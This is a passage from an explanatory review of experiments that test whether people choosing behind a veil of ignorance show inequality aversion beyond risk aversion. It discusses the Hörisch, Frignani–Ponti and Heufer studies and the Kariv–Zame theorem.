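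Someone who wanted a floor of $15,000 and the highest average above it would also give these answers. Society A never meets that floor. Every alternative does except one, whose incomes start at $14,000, and that one still comes closer than A. To separate this person from a maximin chooser, the questionnaire would need a pair in which both societies met the floor, such as $15,000 to $40,000 against $18,000 to $22,000. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups mostly wanted a floor, so this overlap is a serious problem for any study that counts respondents "compatible with maximin". The share of such respondents is weak evidence of how many people would keep raising the lowest income once it was high enough to live on.

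### Caution or concern for equality

People may prefer the narrower range because they want to limit the risk to the grandchild or because they dislike inequality. In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (2008), the economist Hannah Hörisch argued that researchers could interpret answers from the earlier designs as a concern for equality only by assuming that respondents were neutral to risk. Her own experiment paid participants and included a lottery control.

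In 2005, Carlsson and colleagues separated inequality aversion from risk aversion by asking people about lotteries as well as societies. If someone gives up more income for an equal society than their lottery answers can explain, the researchers can treat the excess as inequality aversion. For a person whose lottery answers imply a risk aversion coefficient of 2, the chance of an income in society A is worth about $24,900 for certain, and in society B about $22,400. If they choose B anyway, they are giving up the equivalent of at least $2,500 a year for its smaller income gap.

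Most people in the study were willing to pay something to live in a more equal society. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality. The researchers also concluded that if many people dislike inequality, a raise for a top earner makes others slightly worse off, and above some income these losses can add up to more than the earner gains.

Harsanyi's argument treats the choice a person makes for themselves behind the veil as that person's moral judgement about societies, so it requires the two to match closely. In a 2004 questionnaire study, Kristof Bosmans and Erik Schokkaert compared answers about societies with answers about private risk. In a 2021 survey of the research, Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude that people's preferences behind a veil differ from their preferences as a social planner, who decides for others. They also report that estimates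 of inequality aversion change with the wording of the questions. If so, an estimate from the grandchild questionnaire describes how people choose under one wording, and applying it to tax policy needs a further argument.

### Gambles with life satisfaction

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, made a similar comparison without using income. They recruited 300 people in the United Kingdom, with quotas for age, sex and party, and kept 297 responses. Participants read about the lives of five people, from one with a job they love and a close family to one who is lonely and too ill to work. The median ratings of these lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

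Participants then chose between a certain outcome and a gamble on a better or a worse one. In the personal version, they made a medical decision for themselves. In the policy version, they acted as a policymaker choosing between the same outcome for everyone and a policy that would help some people and harm others. The policy would also affect them, but they did not know whether they would gain or lose. The chance of the worse outcome started at 1 in 2, and the researchers lowered it step by step, to 1 in a million if necessary, until the participant accepted the gamble.

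When neither outcome was death, the median participant refused a personal gamble with a 1 in 2 chance of the bad outcome and accepted it at 1 in 5, but accepted the gamble for society only at 1 in 10. When the bad outcome was death, the median for personal gambles stayed at 1 in 5 and the median for society fell to 1 in 100. In the gambles without death, 79 per cent of participants were averse to risk for themselves and 87 per cent were averse to inequality in society. The two aversions had a correlation of 0.62, but 73 per cent of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk for themselves.

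If people chose for society only to protect themselves, the two kinds of answer should match. The difference therefore suggests that something else mattered, though 73 per cent may be too high. In the results table, this is the share whose aversion to inequality was at least as great as their aversion to risk, and with only eight possible odds, it may include people who scored the same on both. The personal gambles also always came first, and a hospital decision differs from a government policy in more ways than the number of people affected.

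The extra caution need not be a dislike of inequality either. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful with others' lives than with their own, perhaps because they do not know what risks others would accept. People choosing for a grandchild may be more careful in the same way, in which case the grandchild studies would overstate how cautious people are when choosing for themselves.

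Unlike the 2005 study, this one found no link between political views and aversion to inequality. The researchers suggest that asking about life satisfaction keeps people from relying on their usual opinions about money. They also doubt that the answers would change much if the veil were removed by telling participants that the policy would not affect them. Schokkaert and Tarroux's conclusion about social planners is a reason to test this.

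### How far to trust the answers

None of these answers affected what the respondents were paid. Tausch, Potters and Riedl (2010), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Pensions*, warn that people in surveys may say what sounds good, such as that they would support the needy, whereas a paid choice makes them bear the consequences. This would bias the estimates towards equality. Schokkaert and Tarroux defend unpaid questions, arguing that a study of moral norms should not bring in self-interest. But this defence suits questions that ask respondents to choose as a planner better than questions behind a veil, where self-interest is supposed to drive much of the choice. A better argument for unpaid questions is that they can ask about a whole life's income, which no laboratory could afford to pay.

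The income ranges are also unrealistic. In society A, an income between $10,000 and $15,000 is as likely as one between $45,000 and $50,000, whereas in most countries very high incomes are rare. A range also draws attention to its lowest figure, which may lead people to compare only the two minimums. The descriptions usually don't explain why some people earn more than others, although respondents in unpaid studies about merit care a great deal about the reason. The coefficient is also based on the assumption that people approve of any transfer from a richer to a poorer person that leaves their ranking unchanged, but according to Schokkaert and Tarroux, a large fraction of people reject this principle.

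Some extreme answers may be mistakes. A respondent who always ticks the narrower range to finish quickly gives the same answers as someone who follows the maximin rule. Cooper and colleagues tested for confusion by watching 20 people complete the survey over video, and their tolerance for risk did not differ significantly from that of the unsupervised sample. However, a model of consistent preferences fitted the personal choices well for only 53 per cent of participants. The results also depended on how people perceive small probabilities. The median participant's answers implied that a society in which everyone rated their life at 5.7 would be as good as the actual British distribution, which averages 7.45. Adjusting for the common tendency to overweight small probabilities reduced the largest gap of this kind from about 1.8 points to 0.7.

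Some participants refused every policy that carried a risk of death, even at 1 in a million. Harsanyi mocked this behaviour with his example of the flight to Chicago. Their refusals may have reflected a considered view about risking other people's lives, but some of those who left gambles unfinished said they were uncomfortable with questions about death.

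## Separating caution from concern for equality

In paid experiments, researchers separate caution from concern for equality by comparing a veil task with its lottery control. In both tasks, the participant might face a coin flip between €8 and €2. Behind the veil, another person receives the amount that the participant does not, while the lottery pays only the participant. The participant's own prospects are identical, so if they choose a safer option behind the veil than in the lottery, researchers interpret the difference as concern for the distribution.

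Kariv and Zame (2008), in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, worked out the theory behind this comparison. A person who cares only about their own income when they know their position should choose the same way in the lottery and behind the veil. For anyone else, the veil choice follows from their choices in the lottery and when they know their position. Suppose someone finds getting €8 while another person gets €2 as good as getting €7 with nobody else involved, and getting €2 while the other person gets €8 only as good as getting €1. Behind the veil, they value that distribution the same as a coin flip between €7 and €1, and their attitude to ordinary gambles determines how much they like it. The result does not hold for extremely spiteful or altruistic people. It also assumes that replacing one outcome of a gamble with an equally good one never changes how much a person likes the gamble.

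The lottery control cannot detect one kind of concern for others. Suppose a participant cares about the other person's utility as much as their own and thinks the other person is equally cautious. Behind the veil, both face a coin flip between the same two amounts, so whatever is best for one is best for the other, and the participant will choose as they would in the lottery. Comparing the two tasks can show whether people care about the gap between payoffs or about the total, but matching choices do not show that they care only about themselves.

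### Three ways to divide twelve points

Hörisch ran her experiment with 167 students at the University of Mannheim in November 2005. Participant A started with 12 points, worth €1 each, and participant B with nothing. Each point transferred from A to B lost half its value, so making the payoffs more equal reduced their total.

| Points transferred | A receives | B receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
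| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Students could choose any whole number up to 12, but transferring more than 8 only lowers the total and opens a new gap in B's favour. The design depends on transfers reducing the total, because otherwise everyone who disliked risk would split the points equally in the lottery and could not choose more equality behind the veil.

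The students made this choice in three tasks. In the dictator game, A chose the transfer and B had to accept it. In the veil task, students chose the transfer before learning whether they would be A or B, with equal odds. The lottery had the same odds and amounts, but no second person. All 167 students played the lottery; 131 of them also did the veil task, and the other 36 also played the dictator game.

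While half the students in a session did one of the two-person tasks, the other half played the lottery and served as their partners, a role that required no decisions. Every student's own choice therefore determined their payment, whichever position they drew. Students did not learn the result of their first task before starting the second, and the order of the tasks made no detectable difference.

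The control was imperfect because the lottery instructions left out the language of giving as well as the other person. The veil instructions described participants A and B and points that A "transfers", while the lottery instructions described a die that could land on an odd or even number. Hörisch chose this wording to make the lottery easier to understand.

### How much would a cautious student transfer?

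If a student transfers x points, they have equal chances of receiving 12 − x and x/2. Transferring a little more costs them a full point if they become A and gains them half a point if they become B. At the best transfer, an extra point must therefore be worth half as much to them as A as it would be as B. With constant relative risk aversion and a coefficient of r, this condition is

(12 − x)^(−r) = ½ (x/2)^(−r),

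which gives x = 24 / (2 + 2^(1/r)).

| Coefficient r | Best transfer | Best transfer in whole points | Resulting payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4 | 8 and 2 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 6 | 6 and 3 |
| 2 | 7.03 | 7 | 5 and 3.5 |
| 3 | 7.36 | 7 | 5 and 3.5 |
| 4 | 7.53 | 8 | 4 and 4 |

In the formula, the transfer reaches 8 only as the coefficient grows without limit, hence the argument that only an infinitely cautious person would follow the maximin rule. But students could transfer only whole points, so the most cautious of them had to choose between a 5–3.5 split and a 4–4 split. The equal split is better for anyone with a coefficient above about 3.94, so a student who chose it in the lottery was very cautious, but not necessarily infinitely so. Transferring nothing is best only for people with a coefficient below about 0.16.

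A person who is not cautious can make the same choice out of concern for equality. A student who is neutral to risk expects €6 if they transfer nothing and €4 if they split equally. The equal split lowers their expected payoff by €2 and removes a gap of €12, so they will choose it if they are willing to give up more than a sixth of a euro to reduce the gap by one euro. Hörisch wanted to know whether people behind the veil had such a motive. She took Harsanyi to predict that they would be neutral to risk, but his theory requires only that people make the same choice in the lottery as behind the veil.

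### What the students chose

| Average points transferred | All students | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 1.61 | 0.76 | 2.37 |
| Lottery | 3.07 | 2.72 | 3.69 |
| Veil task | 3.48 | 2.81 | 5.00 |

Students transferred more than twice as much behind the veil as in the dictator game. They transferred almost as much in the lottery as behind the veil, so most of what looks like generosity behind the veil could be insurance. The average lottery transfer corresponds to a coefficient of roughly 0.4, far below the 2 to 3 that researchers estimated from the grandchild questionnaires. Lottery transfers varied widely, and 32 per cent of students transferred nothing.

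Few students chose the equal split in either task, but more did so behind the veil (13.7 per cent) than in the lottery (4.2 per cent). Fourteen students chose it behind the veil but not in the lottery, and only three chose it in both. Extreme caution is a poor explanation for the 14 students' apparent maximin choice, because it should have led them to choose the equal split in the lottery too. They were not necessarily following Rawls, though. The equal split has both the highest minimum and the smallest gap between payoffs, so students would choose it whether they wanted to help the worst-off or simply wanted equal payoffs.

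The evidence that the veil raised transfers overall depends on the statistical test. When Hörisch compared all the veil choices with all the lottery choices, the difference was not significant (p = 0.203), so chance could easily have produced it. But this test treats the two sets of choices as if they came from different people, although the same 131 students made both. Some students are much more cautious than others, and that variation can hide a small average change. Comparing each student's two choices removes this variation, and that test found a significant difference (p = 0.037). About 46 students transferred more behind the veil than in the lottery, 28 transferred less and 57 transferred the same amount.

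This second test suits the design better, but it doesn't show why any particular student changed their transfer. Each student made each choice only once, and some might have answered differently if they had played the lottery again. Hörisch found that students who lowered their transfers behind the veil had been much more cautious in the lottery than students who raised them. Random inconsistency would produce this pattern, because a student who happens to transfer a lot the first time will probably transfer less the second time. It would not explain why so many more students raised their transfers than lowered them.

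She also considered whether some students lowered their transfers out of consideration for a partner they thought was less cautious than they were. She had asked students how they thought their lottery transfer compared with the average participant's, but their answers did not help explain the changes.

### Was the effect limited to women?

Of the 40 women, 24 transferred more behind the veil than in the lottery and seven transferred less. Of the 91 men, about 22 transferred more and 21 less. The share of women choosing the equal split rose from 5.1 per cent in the lottery to 25.0 per cent behind the veil, while the share of men rose from 3.7 to 8.8 per cent. The difference between a student's two choices was significant for women (p = 0.006) but not for men (p = 0.790).

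Hörisch described this contrast differently over time. In the abstract of her first version, from January 2007, she wrote that only the women showed an increased concern for equality. In the 2008 version, she wrote that men chose more equal payoffs "mostly for insurance purposes", while women did so both for insurance and because they cared about equality. In the abstract of the final article, published in 2010 under the name Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, she attributed a concern for equality to "many subjects" and did not mention sex.

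The evidence fits the last wording best. Showing that the veil affects women and men differently requires comparing the two effects directly, not just finding a significant result for women and an insignificant one for men. A regression in the 2008 version made this comparison and estimated that the veil raised women's transfers by 1.3 points more than men's, with a p-value of 0.053. This is suggestive, but only 40 women did the veil task.

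### Twenty-four rounds in Alicante

Frignani and Ponti (2011), in *Social vs. risk preferences under the veil of ignorance*, reached a different conclusion with 192 students at the University of Alicante. In each of 24 rounds, students chose one of four options, each with a larger and a smaller prize. In one group, 72 students knew which prize would be theirs. Another 72 chose behind the veil, with equal odds of either prize, and the remaining 48 faced the same options as a lottery. Unlike in Mannheim, each student took part in only one version.

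The researchers assumed that students valued each option by the formula

value = payoff − γ × standard deviation of the two prizes.

The payoff is the student's own prize if they know it and the average of the two prizes otherwise. The coefficient γ measures how much payoff a student will give up to reduce the standard deviation of the prizes, which is half the gap between them. In the lottery, γ reflects only risk aversion. When students know their position, it reflects only inequality aversion, and behind the veil it could reflect both.

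| Version | Estimated γ | Share of students clearly averse to gaps or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known position | 0.267 | 43% |
| Veil | 0.347 | 54% |
| Lottery | 0.316 | 52% |

The veil coefficient was significantly higher than the one for a known position, but not significantly higher than the one for the lottery. In *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, Frignani and Ponti (2012) concluded that "we can simply rely on risk aversion" to explain choices behind the veil. Their results also do not support a general difference between men and women like the one seen in Mannheim. Women had slightly lower coefficients than men behind the veil, and there was no significant difference in the lottery.

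The conclusion is stronger than the estimates justify. Frignani and Ponti's standard errors imply that the true difference between the veil and lottery coefficients could plausibly be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.07. At the upper end, the veil would raise the coefficient by more than a fifth. The uncertainty may be even greater, because students in the veil version played in only six separate groups of 12, too few to reliably estimate how much results vary between groups.

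The table gives a single γ for all students in each version. Frignani and Ponti also estimated γ for each student separately, which gave the shares in the last column, and the spread of these estimates was very similar behind the veil and in the lottery. Ponti and Rossetti (2018), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Behavioral Models Using Experimental Data*, re-analysed the choices with a model that estimates the average γ in each version and how much students vary around it. The average coefficient was now highest for a known position, at 0.288, followed by 0.244 behind the veil and 0.150 in the lottery. The veil coefficient was about 60 per cent above the lottery coefficient, compared with 10 per cent before, but the difference was still not significant. They concluded that their results broadly supported the original interpretation. The estimates are also compatible with a sizeable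 concern for equality that the experiment was too small to detect.

Another limitation is that the formula gives every additional point of a gap the same weight. In the Mannheim task, each point transferred lowers the average payoff by 0.25 and the standard deviation by 0.75. Someone with a γ above one third would therefore split equally, and someone with a γ below one third would transfer nothing. Most of the Mannheim students transferred an amount in between, which the formula can account for only as error.

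### Keeping the other people and fixing the risk

Researchers can also separate the two motives while keeping other people in the experiment. In *Choices in Egalitarian Distribution* (1999; published version 2003), Kroll and Davidovitz let 211 eight-year-olds in Israel choose how to throw a die for candy bars. One throw for the whole group would give every child the same prize, while separate throws could give them different prizes. Each child had the same chance of winning either way, so caution about their own prize gave them no reason to prefer the shared throw. The children voted in secret, and the majority decided.

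A losing throw always paid one bar and a winning individual throw paid four. The researchers varied what a winning shared throw paid.

| Prize for a winning shared throw | Chose the shared throw | Chose individual throws | Did not mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bars | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| 4 bars | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| 3 bars | 30% | 46% | 23% |

Most children wanted equality when they gave up nothing for it, but most did not when it meant giving up one bar out of four. About half the children lived on a kibbutz, a community that shares its income more or less equally, but they did not differ significantly from the city children.

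In the first row, nearly a third of the children chose individual throws even though the shared throw paid more for a win and the same for a loss. Some may have wanted a throw of their own, and others may not have understood the choice. Kroll and Davidovitz suggested that some kibbutz children avoided the largest prize because it seemed impolite. If motives like these affect a third of choices, the 54 per cent who chose the shared throw when the prizes were equal are only rough evidence of a concern for equality. The researchers also could not tell whether children disliked getting less than others or getting more.

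In *Coupled Lotteries*, Koch, Menkhoff and Schmidt (2019) gave a similar choice to adults in about 850 rural households in Thailand. Each person and a neighbour had identical lotteries, and the person chose between one draw for both and a separate draw for each. With a 50 per cent chance of winning, separate draws produce unequal results half the time. Almost 40 per cent chose the joint draw, but the majority did not, although equality would have cost them nothing. Some of the majority may have planned to share their winnings, which helps only when one wins and the other loses, but the researchers found no evidence of this.

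These results point to another reason why veil and lottery choices might match. Separate draws give both neighbours the same chances, even when the results are unequal. A veil task also gives people equal chances, because a fair draw decides who gets the better position. Someone who thinks equal chances make an unequal result fair has no reason to choose more equality behind the veil than in the lottery. That person may still object strongly to inequality that does not come from a fair draw.

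Experiments of this kind also help answer an objection to the lottery control, that people behind the veil may choose more equal payoffs because they are more careful with other people's money, not because they dislike inequality. If so, they should also be more cautious when another person will receive the same payoff. But Adam, Kroll and Teubner (2014), in *A note on coupled lotteries*, found that participants took more risk when a peer's payoff matched theirs than when they chose for themselves alone. They took less risk when the two payoffs were linked but unequal, which suggests that they cared about the inequality.

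### Why the studies disagree

The Mannheim and Alicante results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Mannheim, the average transfer was 13 per cent higher behind the veil than in the lottery, and in Alicante the original coefficient was 10 per cent higher. The two measures are not directly comparable, but both increases were modest. The Mannheim difference became significant only when Hörisch compared each student's own transfers in the two versions. Frignani and Ponti could not do this because different students took part in each version, so their design might well have missed an effect of the same size.

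Two other features of the Alicante experiment may have weakened any concern for equality. First, students drew new positions in each of the 24 rounds and kept all their earnings, so good and bad draws would largely even out. A student who cared about inequality in total earnings therefore had little reason to give up earnings for equality in a single round. This averaging also reduced the risk to students' own earnings, which could have made both coefficients smaller and harder to tell apart. Second, only one partner's choice counted in each pair. In theory this should not matter, since a choice has consequences only if it counts, but it may have led students to think less about the other person.

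An average difference of zero would mean that not knowing their position does not lead people, on average, to choose more equality than they would as insurance for themselves. But Harsanyi's theory requires the two choices to match for each person, which an average cannot show. If half the participants transferred three points more behind the veil and the other half three points less, the average difference would still be zero, although nobody had treated the veil task as a simple gamble.

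On average, the men in Mannheim transferred almost the same amount in both tasks, but 43 of the 91 changed their transfer, in roughly equal numbers in each direction. Some may have wanted more equality when another person was involved, others may have wanted a larger total, and some choices may have been inconsistent. One pair of choices per person is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but researchers can check whether a person keeps moving in the same direction over many pairs. Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2022) did this in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* and found an average difference close to zero, with sizeable groups on both sides of it.

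## Whether attitudes to risk and to inequality go together

Economists ask each person to make dozens of choices at different prices of equality, where the price is the amount the rich position loses for each unit the poor position gains. They can then check whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, sort people into types, and test whether people who are cautious with their own money also want more equality.

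### Choosing at many prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002) pioneered the method with people who already knew their positions. Each participant divided eight budgets with another person, at prices of giving from one third to three. Some participants kept everything, some equalised the payoffs, and some maximised the total. Heufer and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to the veil with 92 students at Xiamen University in China.

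The students chose from forty budgets of the form

q × (payoff of the poor position) + (payoff of the rich position) = z.

The price q was a whole number from 1 to 5, and the budget z took eight values from 50 to 260. With a budget of 110 and a price of 1, an equal split gives each position 55. At a price of 4, an equal split gives each only 22, while leaving the poor position with nothing gives the rich one 110. Students chose by moving a slider beside a pie chart, so they could see the pie shrink as they made the slices more equal. They could not give the poor position more than the rich one.

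Each student chose from each of the forty budgets twice, once behind the veil and once as a lottery that paid only them. Half the sessions began with the veil task and half with the lottery. At the end, the researchers picked one of the student's eighty decisions at random and tossed a coin to determine the payment, which averaged 55 yuan (about $9). If they picked a veil decision, the computer carried out either the student's choice or their partner's.

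Varying the price makes it easier to tell a cautious person from a follower of the maximin rule. In Hörisch's Mannheim experiment the price was always 2 and students could transfer only whole points, so anyone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion above about 4 would split equally. If transfers can be of any size, a person who cares only about their own payoff and has a coefficient of r will set the poor position's payoff at q^(−1/r) times the rich position's, where q is the price. The table gives the percentage of the total payoff that goes to the poor position.

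| Chooser | Price 1 | Price 2 | Price 3 | Price 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Coefficient 1 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 17 |
| Coefficient 2 | 50 | 41 | 37 | 31 |
| Coefficient 4 | 50 | 46 | 43 | 40 |
| Maximin rule | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At a price of 2, someone with a coefficient of 4 is only four points away from the maximin choice, and slightly careless choices can easily hide that gap. At a price of 5, the gap is ten points.

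### Do a person's choices fit together?

Before sorting people into types, researchers check whether each person's choices fit a stable ranking of the options. Suppose a student has a budget of 110, and each unit of money costs 1 in both the poor and the rich position. The student gives 20 to the poor position and 90 to the rich one. Choosing 40 and 50 would have cost only 90, so the student seems to prefer 20 and 90. Later the budget is 170, and each unit costs 3 in the poor position and still 1 in the rich one. The student now chooses 40 and 50, although 20 and 90 would have cost only 150. If the student always prefers more money in either position, no stable ranking can explain both choices.

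The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions of this kind, including longer ones in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a person's choices satisfy the axiom, some consistent ranking can explain them all. Any consistent ranking will do, so students pass if they always split equally, always leave the poor position with nothing, or always give it the same share of the pie without thinking about the price.

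Few people pass perfectly, so researchers measure how close each person comes. Their index is 1 for someone who never contradicts themselves. For anyone else, the researchers shrink the budgets just enough to remove the contradictions, and the index is the fraction of the budget that remains. In the example it is 150/170, or about 0.88, because with a budget of 150 the student could no longer have afforded 20 and 90 with money to spare.

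In Xiamen, only 12 students were perfectly consistent in the lottery and 11 behind the veil, but most students' contradictions were small. The consistency index averaged 0.96 in the lottery and 0.95 behind the veil, compared with 0.80 for simulated students who chose at random. Students were therefore about as consistent when another person's payoff was at stake as when they chose for themselves alone.

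The students' choices fit a stricter test less well. Under constant relative risk aversion, a person should give the poor position the same share of the total whether the budget is 50 or 260, as long as the price stays the same. Only about a third came close to this, with an index of at least 0.90 on a comparable scale. A single coefficient per person, which the grandchild questionnaires also used, is therefore only a rough summary of how these students chose.

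### What the averages hid

On average, students allocated 30.26 to the poor position behind the veil and 30.38 to the bad outcome in the lottery. These averages suggest that they treated the veil as a private gamble, as Frignani and Ponti had concluded from their experiment in Alicante. But individual students varied. One made almost the same choice in all forty pairs. Another put nearly everything on the good outcome in the lottery but split almost equally behind the veil. A third insured heavily in the lottery, even at high prices, and then chose very unequal distributions behind the veil.

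Heufer and colleagues calculated each student's average difference between the two tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of averages that fits the student's choices reasonably well). The interval was entirely above zero for 24 students, who favoured equality, and entirely below zero for 17, who favoured efficiency (a larger total payoff). It included zero for the other 51.

The researchers call these 51 students egoists, which is too strong. Some had wide intervals because their choices varied a lot, so they may have had a preference that the test missed. A lottery control also cannot detect people who care about their partner and assume that the partner is as cautious as they are.

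If every student had treated the two tasks alike, about five of the 92 would have shown a clear difference by chance, compared with the 41 who did. But this calculation treats a student's forty differences as independent, although each student made all the veil choices in one block and all the lottery choices in another. A student who became bolder or more tired between the blocks would appear to have a social preference. The order of the tasks made no clear difference on average, but individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. A second block of lotteries would have shown how often a student's choices change between blocks when nobody else is involved.

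Heufer and colleagues also classified students without relying on averages. They looked for two distributions that a student ranked in opposite orders in the lottery and behind the veil. They counted it as a taste for efficiency if the student ranked the safer distribution higher in the lottery and the one with the larger total higher behind the veil. The reverse counted as a taste for equality. They put students who showed both in an unordered group, and students who showed neither could have used the same ranking in both tasks.

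Without any allowance for error, one such reversal is enough to classify a student. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise, counting only reversals too large for small mistakes to explain. They measured the allowance as a share of the budget.

| Allowance for error | Equality | Efficiency | Unordered | Same ranking in both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 (33%) | 26 (28%) | 20 (22%) | 16 (17%) |
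| 2.5% of the budget | 16 (17%) | 22 (24%) | 7 (8%) | 47 (51%) |
| 5% of the budget | 13 (14%) | 13 (14%) | 1 (1%) | 65 (71%) |

The estimated share of students who ignored the other person is one in six in the first row and seven in ten in the last. The last row is the safer guide to how many people differ by an amount that matters, about 28 per cent of the students. That share is still far from zero, and it is split equally between supporters of equality and supporters of efficiency, which explains why the overall averages match. The two methods rarely gave opposite directions. Of the 41 students with a clear average difference, only one moved to the opposite type under the strictest version of this method.

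A third analysis gave each student a coefficient of relative risk aversion for the lottery and another for the veil. It left out 28 students, some because they were too inconsistent and more because their choices barely responded to the budget. Only two of them dropped out because they split equally too often, so students who stuck to the maximin rule across many prices were rare. Among the other 64, the coefficient was significantly higher behind the veil for 16 students and significantly lower for 10. (The introduction to the 2022 working paper labels these groups inconsistently, so these counts come from its detailed results.)

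The median coefficient was about 1.0 in the lottery and 1.2 behind the veil, well below the 2 to 3 from the grandchild questionnaires. But these estimates assume that students treated the coin as fair. When the researchers let the weight on each outcome vary, 56 of the 64 students chose as if the good outcome were more likely. The typical student gave the bad outcome a weight of about 32 per cent rather than 50. With the weights free to vary, the median coefficients rose to about 1.8 in both tasks, and the number of students whose two coefficients differed significantly fell from 26 to 20. A student who looks willing to gamble may therefore be fairly cautious but optimistic about the coin.

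### Caution did not predict the type

Heufer and colleagues unexpectedly found that a student's type was unrelated to their caution. They estimated how much the students in each group gave to the lottery's bad outcome, depending on the price and budget. Their estimates imply that students in the equality, efficiency and egoist groups all gave it about 31 on average. Behind the veil, where another person would receive the other payoff, the equality group gave the poor position roughly 36 and the efficiency group roughly 22.

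The evidence that attitudes to risk and to inequality are independent is weaker than the evidence for the types. The groups' lottery choices did not differ significantly (p = 0.16, or p = 0.11 with the alternative classification), but with only 17 students in the efficiency group, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. Averaging forty choices makes random inconsistency much less of a problem than in Mannheim, where it may have made caution look related to the direction of change.

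If the finding holds, researchers cannot predict from a person's gambles alone whether they will choose more or less equality behind the veil. A theorem by Shachar Kariv and William Zame identifies what else researchers would need to know about the person.

### How a person's other choices determine their choice behind the veil

Kariv and Zame proved the theorem that underlies the lottery control. A person's private gambles and their choices in front of the veil, where everyone's payoff is certain, together determine their choices behind it if the person meets these conditions:

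- They can rank all the options consistently, and tiny changes in payoffs do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- They consider no distribution worse than one in which everyone gets nothing. This rules out extreme spite.
- For every distribution, there is some sum of money that they would like at least as much if they received it and everyone else got nothing. This rules out extreme altruism.
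- If they replace one outcome of a gamble with another that they like at least as much, the gamble does not become worse. Kariv and Zame call this weak independence.

Kariv and Zame's proof replaces each outcome of the draw with the sum that the person would find equally good if others got nothing, which turns the choice behind the veil into a private gamble. They do not need to assume that people maximise expected utility, so their theorem is more general than Harsanyi's argument.

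The theorem is compatible with all the types in Xiamen. Suppose two people each choose between a distribution of 10 and 2 and an equal distribution of 5 and 5. The first is mildly cautious, with a coefficient of 0.5. In front of the veil, they value an outcome at their own payoff plus half of the lower payoff. The second is more cautious, with a coefficient of 1, and values an outcome at their own payoff plus half of the other person's. The next table shows the sum for themselves alone that each person would find as good as each option.

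| | Private coin flip, 10 or 2 | 5 for certain, alone | 10 and 2 behind the veil | 5 and 5 behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Second person | 4.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 7.5 |

The first person values getting 10 while the other gets 2 at 11, and the reverse at 3. They prefer the risky option in the private gamble but the equal distribution behind the veil. The second person values the same two outcomes at 11 and 7. They take the safe option when alone but choose the unequal distribution behind the veil, because they get some satisfaction from the other person's 10 even when they end up with 2. The more cautious person chooses the less equal distribution. Researchers who knew only how these people gamble would predict both veil choices wrongly, but they would predict both correctly if they also knew how each person divides money in front of the veil.

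Kariv and Zame use counterexamples to show why they need to exclude extreme spite and altruism. For example, someone might care only about how far their payoff is ahead of the other person's. In a private gamble, the other person gets nothing, so the chooser can never be behind. Their choices in front of the veil show that they would rather be 2 behind than 8 behind, but not how much more they would mind being 8 behind in a gamble. Behind the veil, they are equally likely to be ahead or behind, so their choice depends on how much more they would mind. Two people like this could therefore agree on every private gamble and every choice in front of the veil but disagree behind it.

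The definition of a private gamble treats being alone as equivalent to having others who get nothing, which is a less obvious assumption. A laboratory lottery usually involves no other person. Someone who feels guilty about receiving 10 while a partner gets nothing may feel no guilt about winning 10 alone, and the theorem would then not apply directly to their laboratory choices.

Kariv and Zame also argue that if moral preferences, meaning preferences about society behind a veil, follow from a person's tastes about risk and about other people's payoffs, they can be just as arbitrary as those tastes. Harsanyi and Rawls, by contrast, both thought that moral preferences must meet standards of rationality that ordinary tastes need not meet. Kariv and Zame make a good argument against the idea that the veil alone turns ordinary tastes into moral judgements. But Rawls can answer that his parties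 do not know their own attitude to risk and so cannot bring it to the choice. The theorem applies to people who keep their tastes behind the veil, as laboratory participants do.

### Testing the theorem

*Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Kariv and Zame, 2009) reported mixed results from an early test with people at the University of California, Los Angeles and at Yale Law School. Participants chose from budget lines in private gambles, in front of the veil, and behind it, which allowed two direct checks.

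One check concerned selfish people, who give nothing away in front of the veil. They should choose behind it as they do in a private gamble, and many did, but a substantial number did not. The other check concerned people who treat themselves and the other person symmetrically in front of the veil, so that getting a while the other gets b is as good as the reverse. Behind the veil, the draw only determines which of two equally good outcomes occurs, so these people should choose the same distribution with or without the veil, but some did not.

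Kariv and Zame suggested that these participants might violate weak independence, or might not be choosing by a consistent ranking. They also combined each person's gambles and veil choices to test whether one ranking could explain both. The test was too weak, because it gave similar results for selfish people, who should have passed, and for others, who didn't have to.

In *Linking Social and Personal Preferences*, Zame, Tungodden and colleagues (2026) set out necessary and sufficient conditions for the link between the two and tested it in full, using risky choices for oneself, social choices without risk, and social choices with risk. The veil task is a special case of the last kind, in which a draw decides who gets which payoff. Participants were generally consistent within each kind of choice but often made some errors. The researchers therefore compared the three kinds using a revealed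 preference test that allows for errors, and found that the choices of a large majority fitted the theory.

Allowing for errors is reasonable, because people who contradict themselves a little within their private gambles cannot be expected to match those gambles perfectly in their social choices. But the allowance also makes the theory harder to reject, and the 2009 experiment showed that a test of this kind can pass people it should tell apart. The result is best understood as showing that most people depart from the theory by no more than their own inconsistency would explain. This still matters for experiments on the veil, because it suggests that people do not generally switch to a separate moral way of choosing when risk and other people's payoffs come together.

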